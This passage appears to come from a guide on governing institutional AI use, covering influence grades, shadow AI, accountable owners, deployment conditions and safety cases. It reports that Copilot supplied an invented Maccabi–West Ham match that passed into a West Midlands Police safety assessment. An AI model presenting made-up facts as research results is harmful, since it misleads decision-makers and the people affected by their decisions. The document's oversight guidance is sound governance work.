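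The clinicians can't discover this from their own work. They see 61 letters, of which 38 turn out not to be urgent, so they may reasonably conclude that the system is overcautious. If the hospital judged the system by their corrections, it would count 38 errors a day, each of which takes up some of a clinician's reading time. A second clinician reading the same 61 letters would not find either of the missed patients. Someone would have to read letters from the other 439, of which about one in 220 is urgent.

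A real hospital could count the 61 flagged and 439 unflagged letters from its own records, but it could not learn from the map alone that two of the unflagged letters were urgent. Staff would have to read unflagged letters to find that out. Even before they do, the map shows that any missed patients would be among those letters and that no existing step would find them.

### A scale of influence

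Two systems with the same accuracy can leave people very different chances to prevent harm. A five-grade scale describes the difference:

| Grade | What the AI output does | Example | What can still prevent harm from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Gives a person one thing to consider among others | A tool lists a patient's medicines for a pharmacist who also has the full record | The pharmacist notices the mistake |
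| Orders the queue | Determines which cases people see first | Software ranks tax returns, and inspectors start at the top | Someone reaches the misplaced case in time |
| Sets the default | Takes effect unless a person changes it | A loan screen opens with "decline" already selected | The loan officer changes the selection |
| Decides | Settles the case before any person reviews it | A system rejects a benefit claim, and a clerk posts the letter | The claimant appeals |
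| Acts | Carries out the decision through other software | An AI agent stops the payment itself | Someone notices and reverses the action |

The grade measures how much room people have to intervene, not how bad an error would be, so a map should record the possible harm separately. For example, a tool that supplies the wrong blood type is more dangerous than an agent that books the wrong meeting room. An agent's grade also depends on its permissions, because an agent that is only allowed to draft a payment change can't stop a payment.

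A use can have more than one grade. For the 61 flagged letters, the hospital's system orders the queue, since a clinician then reads each letter and judges its urgency. For the other 439, the system in practice decides that the patients can wait, because no clinician opens an unflagged letter and changes its label, though any of them is allowed to. This part of the use should be graded as a decision on the map, even if the hospital's managers might call it a default.

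Mappers can test a claimed grade by checking how often people change the output. If nobody has changed a default in a year, it may in practice be the final decision, or it may have been right nearly every time. To tell which, the mapper has to check whether anyone looked at the cases and had the time and information to disagree.

Police use of facial recognition in Britain shows how AI output can influence decisions more than intended. Forces compare images from sources such as security cameras with their photographs of people they have held in custody. A match is meant to supply information that investigators must corroborate through further enquiries. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a summary of a review by the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, some less experienced investigators did not always understand this.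 Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) adds that inspectors found investigators did not always corroborate potential matches before acting on them. A match also does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

Police forces make more than 300,000 such searches a year. The published summaries do not include the number of arrests that followed an uncorroborated match, so the size of the problem is unclear. When an investigator arrests someone on a match alone, the software has in effect selected the suspect, yet a map based on the official guidance would put that search in the lowest grade.

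### Influence without a recommendation

AI output can determine a decision without recommending anything, as happened with the summary that left out an asylum seeker's imprisonment. This can also happen when a group makes the decision. Suppose a model condenses a child protection team's 90-page case file to one page for a meeting and leaves out that a former partner with a conviction for violence has moved back into the home. Everything on the page is true, and a social worker, a nurse and a police officer all read it and agree that the child can stay.

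An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. Someone who knows the family might question a wrong name or date, but nothing on the page would prompt them to ask about the missing conviction. The minutes will record a unanimous human decision, but the three professionals' agreement counts for less than it seems to because they all relied on the same summary.

For a summary, the map should record whether readers can reach the full source from the same screen and how often they open it. Many document systems log this. If staff opened the full file in only 3 of the last 200 cases, the summary almost always replaced the file in practice.

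Rankings can also have a large effect without excluding anyone. Imagine that software ranks 200 restaurants by their risk of breaking hygiene rules, and a city's inspectors have time to visit only the first 30. The ranking determines which 170 go unvisited, even though the software hasn't classified them as safe. If two inspectors go on leave and the team manages only 20 visits, ten more restaurants go unvisited without anyone deciding to skip them. The map should record how far down the list people actually get.

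Most of the resulting mistakes won't appear in the inspectors' records. If inspectors don't visit a restaurant with rats in its kitchen, the city may hear about the problem only when customers fall ill. Inspectors will find plenty of violations at high-ranked restaurants, which will make the ranking look successful. The city would have to inspect some lower-ranked restaurants to find out whether it is.

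AI output can also lose its label when people copy it. A sentence from a chatbot may go into an email, then a plan, then a formal report. Readers of the report have no reason to doubt that the department named on the cover wrote the sentence. This happened at West Midlands Police in 2025.

### The football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group, which recommends safety conditions for events. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give Maccabi's fans any tickets. The decision caused a national controversy, and both the police inspectorate and a committee of MPs examined the evidence behind it.

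One item in that evidence was a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable, eventually explained its origin in a letter to the MPs. Guildford (2026) gave these steps:

- On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain, and emailed the results to the silver commander, the officer in charge of the tactical plan.
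- The silver commander noted the information in his plan.
- On 17 September the intelligence manager briefed it to the first meeting of the gold group, which set the overall strategy.
- The match then appeared in the document of 23 October that the force prepared for the safety advisory group.

The search ranked lowest on the scale of influence because it only supplied information. But the answer passed through an email, a plan and a briefing into a formal assessment, and nobody removed it.

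The force had an intelligence structure that could have checked the claim. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in a letter to the Home Secretary that some of the information in the written assessment had not passed through that structure (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). He also found that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had not helped prepare the assessment. A map based on the force's official procedure would have included a validation step that some of the material never reached.

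The false match did not by itself cause the ban. The group had already given its advice on 16 October, and the document with the match went to a meeting on 24 October, called to reconsider the question. Cooke reviewed recordings of the earlier oral briefings and found none of the later document's inaccuracies, although he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban.

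Other AI material may have reached the group before its decision. On 10 October the gold commander wrote to the group's chair, who wanted a clearer rationale for keeping the fans out. According to the Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the letter contained questionable information about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and some of that information came from an AI search. The committee relied partly on confidential evidence and did not identify which claims came from the search, so nobody outside the investigations can say how much the AI output contributed to the ban.

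People made many of the errors without AI. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written assessment and attributed only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. Another was the claim that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed, a figure Guildford later described to the MPs as a professional assumption. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's view of the fans. A ban on AI searches would have kept out the invented match, but the assessment would still have been unbalanced.

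The force's leaders were slow to learn where the match had come from. On 1 December Guildford told the MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it was the result of an AI search. At a second Home Affairs Committee hearing, on 6 January 2026, he said "We do not use AI" and explained that an officer had done a Google search. He had also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI tools to prepare the document, but another interviewee had told them plainly that the error came from Copilot.

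Guildford wrote that he learned of the Copilot search on 9 January, four months after it happened. His earlier explanation had some basis, because the force's football officer had also searched Google. Someone who asks where a claim came from may get a plausible answer about one search and never hear of the other. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but found that people within the force had disclosed the use of AI by the time of the January hearing. It criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it.

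Guildford has since retired. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

An institution can look for AI's influence on a serious decision by picking ten factual claims from a report that led to it and asking for the original source of each. An earlier plan or email doesn't count as a source, because it may only repeat the claim. In Birmingham, anyone who asked for the West Ham match report would have found that it didn't exist, whether or not they suspected AI.

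### Finding AI use that nobody has listed

Shadow AI, like the Copilot search, is by definition missing from the official inventory. Institutions have five common ways to look for it, and each can miss a different part:

| Method | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Uses that staff recognise as AI and are willing to admit | Uses that they forget, don't recognise or fear to mention |
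| Procurement records | Paid products, with a vendor and a budget holder | Free tools, personal accounts and features that a vendor added after the purchase |
| Network logs | Connections from the institution's devices to known AI services | Private phones, AI inside approved products, and what staff did with the output |
| Interviews | Reasons for using a tool, and the shortcuts people take | Habits people no longer notice, and anything they want to hide |
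| Observation | What people actually do on an ordinary day | Rare uses, other shifts, and behaviour that stops while someone is watching |

Self-report takes the least effort, and the US Department of Agriculture built its whole inventory on it. It works worst where people could be penalised for their answers. In October 2026 the police watchdog warned that officers who believed they were doing the right thing could face a misconduct investigation, and potentially dismissal, because they did not know what AI use their force allowed. It urged forces to make their conditions of use clear and to communicate them regularly (IOPC, 2026). The warning was about policy, but it suggests that some officers who name the AI tools they use in an inventory survey could expose themselves to investigation.

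One remedy is a period in which staff can disclose their AI use without punishment. A blanket amnesty would excuse people who had put patients' records into a public chatbot, and an employer can't promise what an outside regulator will do. The employer could make a narrower promise, such as not to discipline staff who report unapproved use by a certain date if the use caused no harm. It should tell them which disclosures it would have to pass on.

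Network logs don't depend on anyone's honesty, but they record little about why someone connected. A log might show that an intelligence analyst opened Copilot at 10:15, but it would not normally show that the answer went into a commander's plan. Logs also raise privacy questions, and staff who feel watched may switch to their phones. Logs are therefore more useful for choosing whom to interview than for catching individuals. If 40 people in a department connected to a chatbot last month and only 3 mentioned it in the survey, someone should interview staff in that department.

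In the West Midlands case, inspectors interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. They learned from the interviews what official statements had not revealed. Few institutions would do this much for every piece of work, and even a thorough interviewer depends on someone being willing to talk. It helps to ask about a specific case with the paperwork at hand. "How did you find the date of this match?" is a better question than "Do you use AI?" because the person can answer it without deciding what counts as AI.

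Observation takes the most time, so an institution should save it for work in which an error could do serious harm. For example, someone might spend a day beside the staff who decide which benefit claims to refuse and note each program they open. The observer shouldn't be their manager. Observing on a quiet day will miss a tool that staff use only for the month-end backlog, so the observer should also ask what they do differently when work piles up.

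No combination of these methods guarantees a complete map. An institution with little time should start from its most consequential decisions, such as arrests or refusals of benefits, and search the work that leads to them for AI output. It should repeat the search when a vendor issues a major update or staff change how they work. In the invented hospital, the map would be wrong as soon as clinicians started reading a new feature's summaries of the 61 flagged letters instead of the letters themselves.

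When the search finds an unlisted use, the institution should find out what the person needed from the tool before stopping it. Guildford told the MPs that officers had first looked in the national football intelligence system and found no relevant information, so one of them searched the web. A senior officer confirmed that Maccabi had played in Britain, but that the system held nothing about those matches and nobody had recorded any incidents. One of the MPs asked why the force had not accepted that as the answer. If a form requires a previous fixture and leaves no room for "nothing recorded", staff will keep looking for something to enter, whether or not they have Copilot.

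## Naming who answers for the system

### Four meanings of "accountable"

In the invented hospital, the system misses two urgent referral letters a day, and those patients join the routine waiting list. Suppose one of them dies while waiting, and her family asks who was accountable. The hospital could give four answers, because people use the word in four senses:

- **Doing the task.** A clerk booked the routine appointment.
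- **Approving the system.** A committee agreed to buy it.
- **Answering for the outcome.** Someone has to explain to the family and the board why the system missed the letter, and then change the system or stop it.
- **Paying for the harm.** The hospital's insurer will settle the claim.

The hospital can probably name the clerk, the committee and the insurer within an hour, but it may then find that answering for the outcome is nobody's job. The clerk worked from a label she couldn't change, and the committee judged the system as it was when they met, perhaps 18 months earlier. The insurer can pay the family without anyone learning what went wrong, but the system will then miss two more letters tomorrow.

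A person can answer for an outcome without being at fault. Every screening system misses some cases, and the person who answers for this one may have made sensible decisions. That person still has to know how many letters the system misses, explain why the hospital accepted that number, and decide whether it is still acceptable.

### How committees and shared sign-off leave a gap

Institutions often divide approval among departments. The lawyers read the contract, IT checks security, the privacy officer checks where the data goes, and a senior doctor confirms that the product suits the clinic. Each may do this well without anyone asking how many urgent letters will be among the 439 that nobody reads. Adding signatures can make this worse, because each person who signs assumes that one of the others has already asked. The lawyers at Butler Snow relied on one another in the same way.

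A committee is also poorly placed to oversee a system after launch, because it may meet only once a month, and no single member has the job of noticing when the system gets worse between meetings or the power to act on it alone. If the system harms someone, a member who had doubts can truthfully say that the majority decided.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found a similar gap in some firms that deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Firms that added governance afterwards still had gaps in accountability.

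Committees are still useful for refusing bad proposals and questioning owners who have grown attached to their systems. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told MPs that a dedicated AI risk committee could be an example of good practice (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Such a committee can approve proposals and challenge owners, provided one named person answers for the system between meetings.

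### What an accountable owner needs

The owner must have the authority to stop the system without anyone else's approval. In the hospital, the owner also needs a budget, because clinicians have to read all 500 letters a day instead of 61 when the system is off. An owner who can't pay for the extra hours would hesitate to switch it off, since urgent letters would wait in a backlog with the rest.

The owner also needs performance data, including data that routine work doesn't produce. The clinicians' corrections don't reveal patients the system missed, so the owner must be able to assign someone to read a sample of the unflagged letters.

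Overseeing a system takes time, so the hospital should write the hours into the owner's job. A consultant who already runs a full clinic can't properly oversee 30 systems as well. Owners don't need to understand a model's mathematics, but they need to know which errors it makes and how often. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the Treasury Committee that, in a survey the Bank had run with the FCA, only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

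The hardest thing to provide the owner is protection when stopping the system costs money. Switching it off causes an immediate expense that colleagues will trace to the owner, while leaving it running may harm patients without anyone connecting the harm to the system. Most people in that position would wait for more evidence. The hospital can reduce the pressure by agreeing in writing, before launch, not to penalise an owner who stops the system in good faith, even if the alarm proves false. It can also avoid tying the owner's pay and promotion to the savings the system was meant to produce.

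Stopping the system can also harm patients by creating a sudden backlog. The hospital could therefore require the owner to explain each stop to an executive, but only afterwards. If the owner had to justify the stop first, the system would keep running in the meantime.

Choosing the owner means compromising on seniority. A chief executive has the authority and the money but will rarely look at the error figures, while the analyst who looks at them every week can't stop the system. The best candidate is usually the head of the service that uses the system, who sees the system's effects and already controls staff and a budget. If that person championed the purchase, someone else should also review the error figures.

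One test is to ask who could switch the system off tonight, then phone that person to check that they know. In a badly prepared hospital, the head of the referral service may say that IT would do it, the IT engineer on call may say that only the vendor can, and the vendor's help desk may be closed until nine the next morning. A well-prepared hospital can give a name, a deputy for holidays and a phone number, and the person who answers knows how staff will handle the letters that arrive at seven with the system off.

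### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over its behaviour. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

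One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but Elish pointed out that automation had also left pilots with little practice in flying by hand.

In the hospital, an investigator who starts from the missed patient's booking will reach the clerk first because her name is on it, although she had no reason to doubt the label "routine" and no power to change it. The clinicians are more senior, but they had no more control over this letter.

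An institution can look for moral crumple zones before anything goes wrong. For each person whose name will appear in the records, it should ask what that person could see and change if the system made an error, and how long they would have to act. If they could do almost nothing, the institution should either give them real control or state in writing that someone else answers for the error.

### The professional's objection

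Many doctors, lawyers and engineers would object that whoever signs the work must answer for it. Patients and judges take a signature to mean that a qualified person is responsible for the work. If professionals could blame the software, the signature would mean nothing, and they would have less reason to check. The court in Alabama rightly took this view of the lawyers who filed invented citations, because the partner who used ChatGPT could have looked up each case before adding it.

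The objection is weaker when the person who signs has no practical way to check. Such a person should sometimes refuse to sign, just as a surgeon should refuse to operate with dirty instruments. But a surgeon can see that the instruments are dirty, while a clinician who signs off 61 flagged letters sees no evidence of errors in the other 439. Refusing also harms a junior employee far more than it harms the institution, which can often find someone else to sign.

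A fatal crash in Arizona shows why blaming the operator can be fair but insufficient. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The federal National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

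The driver could have watched the road, so she was not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. But punishing her did nothing to correct how Uber supervised its other drivers. A workable rule is that people who sign are responsible for how they judge what they have the means to examine, and the accountable owner is responsible for whether they have those means. Both may be responsible for the same accident.

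### How the UK attaches duties to named people

Since 2016, Britain has tried to solve this problem in finance by law. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Its proposals led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

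The regime requires a regulator to approve people before they take certain senior roles. Each senior manager has a "statement of responsibilities" that describes what that person answers for. The regulators also list "prescribed responsibilities" that firms must allocate to particular senior managers. Banks, insurers and the largest of the other firms must keep a map that brings the statements together and shows who reports to whom. Anyone who reads the map can spot activities that nobody has been named to answer for.

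If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can act against a senior manager when it can show three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator has to prove all three, so a manager is not automatically guilty when something goes wrong. Whether steps were reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what the manager knew or should have known and how well they supervised the work they delegated.

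A failed IT project at the bank TSB shows how this can apply to a system that someone else supplies. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a sister company, and many customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had broken a conduct rule that also requires "reasonable steps", because he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform.

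According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, the regime has no dedicated senior manager role for AI, and the regulators do not plan to create one. Responsibility instead falls to the senior manager in charge of the activity in which AI is used. When the chair of the Treasury Committee suggested that the chief executive and chief risk officer would primarily be accountable, Geale replied that it could also be the head of the business unit. He said that "somebody is on the hook" and that this was why firms were adopting more sophisticated models cautiously.

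The regulators need a named manager partly because they can't inspect every model themselves. Geale told the MPs that he would not expect his supervisors to examine individual models, and that they would probably not spot a rogue piece of data. Supervisors look at a firm's controls and at what happens to its customers, so the named manager has to know things about the system that the regulator will not find out.

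### What Parliament and the regulator said in 2026

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance about AI it expected senior managers to have. The FCA replied by referring to a 2024 update on how the existing regime applies to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It also promised to publish examples of good and poor practice.

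The FCA published those examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). They include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and seeking expert help where needed. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in a speech the same day that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems. Six days earlier, the FCA's chief executive had told the committee that he was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

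The examples create no new requirements and leave firms to judge what is proportionate for each use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). This lets a small broker do less than a large bank, but a manager can't know in advance whether a regulator will consider her steps reasonable. Rundle complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an Investment Week opinion article, that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. Unsure managers may collect documents to protect themselves, a habit Michael Power described in his study of auditing.

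The regime may fit less well as AI systems begin to act by themselves. In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Mills found the rules sound where AI supports human decisions. But he said they were based on people making and approving decisions, "with clear lines of accountability to named individuals", and that AI changes this (Health & Protection). The review recommends monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the rules. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the senior managers' regime to stay as it is, with some clarification for autonomous AI.

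In a Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 UK financial firms, only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). If an agent can make thousands of payments before anyone looks, its owner would have little chance to intervene in a particular one. The owner could still answer for the limits on what the agent may do and for how quickly staff can stop it.

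Hospitals are outside the regime, but they can copy its statement of responsibilities, its map, its limits on sharing responsibilities and its provision for absences. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, new FCA guidance allows two senior managers to split a prescribed responsibility only in limited circumstances. This makes it harder for each to assume that the other is watching. When a senior manager is absent, rules in force since April 2026 give the firm 12 weeks to apply for approval of a temporary replacement, who can act until the regulator decides and must follow the senior managers' conduct rules (FCA). A hospital can name a deputy without a regulator's approval, but needs to do so before the owner goes on leave.

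### A responsibility table for the hospital

In the hospital, the accountable owner is the consultant who runs the referral service. The table shows how the owner's role differs from those of the other people involved.

| Who | What they decide | What they see | What they can stop | What they do if the vendor changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner (head of the referral service) | Whether and for which letters the hospital uses the system | False alarms, complaints, and missed urgent letters found in a sample of unflagged ones | All use of the system, immediately | Decides whether to keep using it while staff test the new version |
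| IT | How the system connects to the hospital's records and who has access | Outages, error messages and version numbers, but not whether a flag is correct | The connection, when the owner asks or in a security emergency | Tells the owner the same day if the version changes |
| Frontline clinician | Whether a flagged letter is urgent | The 61 flagged letters, but none of the other 439 | The effect of a wrong flag on one patient | Reports any change in the number or kind of letters flagged |
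| Vendor | The model's design, training and updates | Its own test results and whatever data the hospital shares | An update, or the whole service | Tells the owner beforehand what will change and why |
| Executive (medical director) | Who the owner is and how much money and time they have | The owner's regular reports and any serious incident | Use of the system, or the owner's appointment | Pays for extra testing or reading if the owner needs it |

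Only the owner sees both kinds of error, and that depends on someone reading a sample of unflagged letters. If the hospital cancels that reading to save money, nobody listed in the table can see which patients were missed, and the owner can no longer meaningfully answer for them. The owner should tell the medical director this in writing.

The hospital should let the medical director restart a system that the owner has stopped, since the owner may be wrong, but the director should record the decision and the reasons. From then on, the director answers for the outcome, because an owner can't answer for a system that somebody else insisted on running.

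### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the vendor updates its model one weekend to produce fewer false alarms. The new model may also miss more urgent letters, but anyone who sees only the flagged letters would think it had improved. On Monday the clinicians find fewer letters in their queue, and a larger share of them are urgent. IT sees the system running normally, the vendor's tests show an improvement, and the medical director hears that the clinicians are pleased.

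The owner has to learn of the update before it takes effect, so the hospital's contract needs to require the vendor to give advance notice. IT should also check the version number in case the vendor forgets. If the vendor runs one model for all its customers, the hospital may be unable to keep the old version. The owner then has to choose between using the new model untested for a while and paying clinicians to read every letter until staff have tested it.

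If the new model misses a patient in its first week, who answers for it depends partly on what the vendor disclosed. If the vendor gave proper notice of the change and the owner kept the system on, the owner answers for that choice. If the vendor gave no notice, it has to answer to the hospital for that failure and may have to pay. The owner still has to explain to the patient why the hospital relied on a model that could change without anyone there noticing.

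Financial firms have this problem in much of their most important work. Lewis Silkin reports that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey rated as highly material, and that firms increasingly negotiate contract terms on model updates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA holds firms responsible for the AI they buy as well as the AI they build, and its examples of good practice include planning for a supplier's updates. A hospital could write the same duty into the owner's job description, requiring the owner to decide whether the hospital will keep using the model each time it changes.

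## Stating the conditions under which the system may be used

Deployment conditions are written limits on how staff may use the system. If the model changes, the owner needs these limits to judge whether to keep using it. Anyone who wants to go beyond them has to ask the owner for a new decision.

### What the statement contains

A full statement of deployment conditions covers nine points:

- the purpose, described as the decision that the output supports
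- the kinds of case that staff may and may not put through the system
- the people who may use it
- the inputs it needs, such as a complete letter or a recent blood test
- the reliability that the work requires
- the human review that must take place, and who does it
- forbidden uses of the output
- the date on which the approval expires
- the changes that void the approval before that date

A bank that has tested its credit model only on people with salaries might rule out using it for self-employed applicants, so that a loan officer assesses them without a score. It might also forbid staff to use anyone's score to decide which customers to chase for overdue payments. The model may be quite accurate for salaried customers, but nobody has tested it for that purpose.

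When an expiry date arrives, staff go back to working without the system unless the owner has looked at the evidence again. If no date is set, the system keeps running until someone finds the time to question it. People forget dates in documents, so it helps if access to the system ends automatically on the expiry date.

### Vague and testable conditions

A condition is testable if two people who examine the same records would agree on whether staff met it. "Use with appropriate oversight" is not testable, because a clinic where doctors read every AI-drafted letter and one where a manager glances at a chart once a month could both claim to comply. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, argues that the human involved must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to do so competently and reliably.

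The table rewrites three vague conditions, using invented limits.

| Vague condition | Testable condition | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Use with appropriate oversight | Before signing an AI-drafted letter that stops a benefit, a caseworker opens the claimant's full file. The caseworker can change the letter without a manager's permission. | When caseworkers opened the files, and what they changed in the letters |
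| Do not use for complex cases | Do not score loan applicants who are self-employed or who moved to the country in the past two years. | The number of such applicants who have a score |
| Output must be sufficiently accurate | In a monthly check of 500 dictated prescriptions, the software gets the dose wrong in no more than one. | The pharmacist's results for each month |

Testable conditions have drawbacks too. A caseworker can open a file and close it unread, and a list of exclusions will leave out cases that nobody thought of. It is therefore worth adding a general instruction to ask the owner about any case that seems unlike those listed, even though an inspector would find it hard to check. Staff also won't remember 30 exclusions, so the software should apply them where possible, for example by refusing to score a self-employed applicant.

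### The hospital's statement

The invented hospital's statement could look like this:

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help clinicians find urgent referral letters |
| Cases included | Typed letters from family doctors about adults |
| Cases excluded | Letters about children, handwritten letters and letters with missing pages; a clinician reads these without the system |
| Users | Clinicians and booking clerks in the referral service who can explain when not to rely on the system |
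| Required inputs | Every page of the letter, in a legible scan |
| Required reliability | After human review, at most one urgent letter a day is left in the routine pile (24 of 25 caught), on average over four weeks |
| Required human review | A clinician reads every flagged letter in full. Clinicians also read enough unflagged letters to meet the reliability target. Before launch, the owner writes in how many and how staff choose them. |
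| Forbidden uses | Rejecting a referral, deciding which urgent patient goes first, or judging the performance of family doctors |
| Expiry | Twelve months after launch; unless the owner renews the approval, clinicians go back to reading every letter |
| Changes that void approval | A new model version, a new group of patients or source of letters, or a new workflow |

All 500 letters a day in the example fall within the included cases.

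The reliability target covers the software and the clinicians together. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets its targets for an AI agent combined with its human reviewers. On its own, the hospital's system misses the target because it leaves two urgent letters a day in the routine pile. Clinicians picking letters from that pile at random would have to read about half of it to find, on average, one of the two. A clinician who mistakenly marks a flagged urgent letter as routine would also add to the number left behind. Until the hospital has a practical way to find the extra letter, the owner can't complete the statement, and the system can't go live under it.

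The target needs an averaging period because the number of misses varies from day to day. If each urgent letter has a 1 in 25 chance of staying in the routine pile, independently of the others, the hospital will miss an average of one a day, but two or more on about one day in four. A strict daily limit of one would put the hospital in breach nearly every week, even when it was performing as planned. Over four weeks, the target allows 28 of 700 urgent letters to stay in the routine pile.

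The hospital must also choose who decides whether a letter was urgent. It could ask two senior clinicians to judge each letter without seeing whether the system flagged it, because people measuring the system's misses may be inclined to agree with its flags if they can see them.

Leaving one urgent letter a day in the routine pile affects about 365 patients a year, and the hospital has to be able to defend that number to them. The obvious comparison is with clinicians reading all 500 letters, because tired people miss urgent letters too. If the clinicians miss two a day, the target would be an improvement. If they miss one a week, the system would put more patients at risk, and the hospital would need a very good reason to use it, such as evidence that the patients it does find get treatment much sooner.

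### Changes that void approval

Test results support only the use that staff tested. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, found that AI products "may iterate rapidly, perform differently in different settings" and depend on the people and workflows around them, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

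A new model version is the easiest change to recognise, if the vendor gives notice of it. The patient population or the workflow can change while the software stays the same. For example, the hospital might take over referrals from a neighbouring town where doctors put the reason for referral on the second page, or a manager might halve the time clinicians have for each letter. After either change, the old test results would no longer describe how many urgent letters the clinicians catch.

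A new function can change which laws apply. AI scribes record and summarise conversations between clinicians and patients. In July 2026 the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, MHRA (2026), confirmed that a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it solely for tasks such as transcribing, or drafting letters for a clinician to review. A product that supports diagnosis, or places orders without a clinician's review, is a medical device and must meet the relevant safety requirements. A hospital that approved a scribe for drafting letters therefore needs a new approval if an update lets the scribe order tests automatically, even if the drafts are as good as before.

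If every small update voided the approval, the owner would spend most of their time re-approving software, and staff might stop reporting changes. The hospital can avoid this by deciding in advance how much review each kind of change needs. A new button colour needs only a note, a minor change to the model might require staff to rerun a fixed set of test letters, and a new group of patients requires a full review. The commission recommended a similar approach for manufacturers, using predetermined change control plans that set limits on planned changes to a device. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already uses this approach. The UK government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, but the details of the new rules are still in development, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

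To avoid a sudden backlog, the owner may let staff keep using the system while they test the change, but that is a new approval and needs an early expiry date and the owner's written reasons.

### The safety case

Deployment conditions set limits on a system's use, and a safety case justifies use within those limits. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, such as railways and petrochemicals, later adopted them.

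The argument in a safety case usually starts from risks. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that an organisation has to show that it has understood all the relevant risks and dealt with them sufficiently. By contrast, a manufacturer can comply with a technical standard by following each of its requirements, and buyers may then assume that the product is safe. But a hospital could follow every rule about encrypting referral letters without dealing with the risk that the system misses a patient's letter.

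A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument. The hospital's main claim is that at most one urgent letter a day stays in the routine pile. This depends on several smaller claims:

- The scanning software passes on the text correctly. Staff can compare a sample of scans with the original letters.
- The system and the clinicians together catch 24 of 25 urgent letters. Staff can test this on the hospital's own letters.
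- The service can carry on safely when the system fails. Staff can rehearse a day without it.

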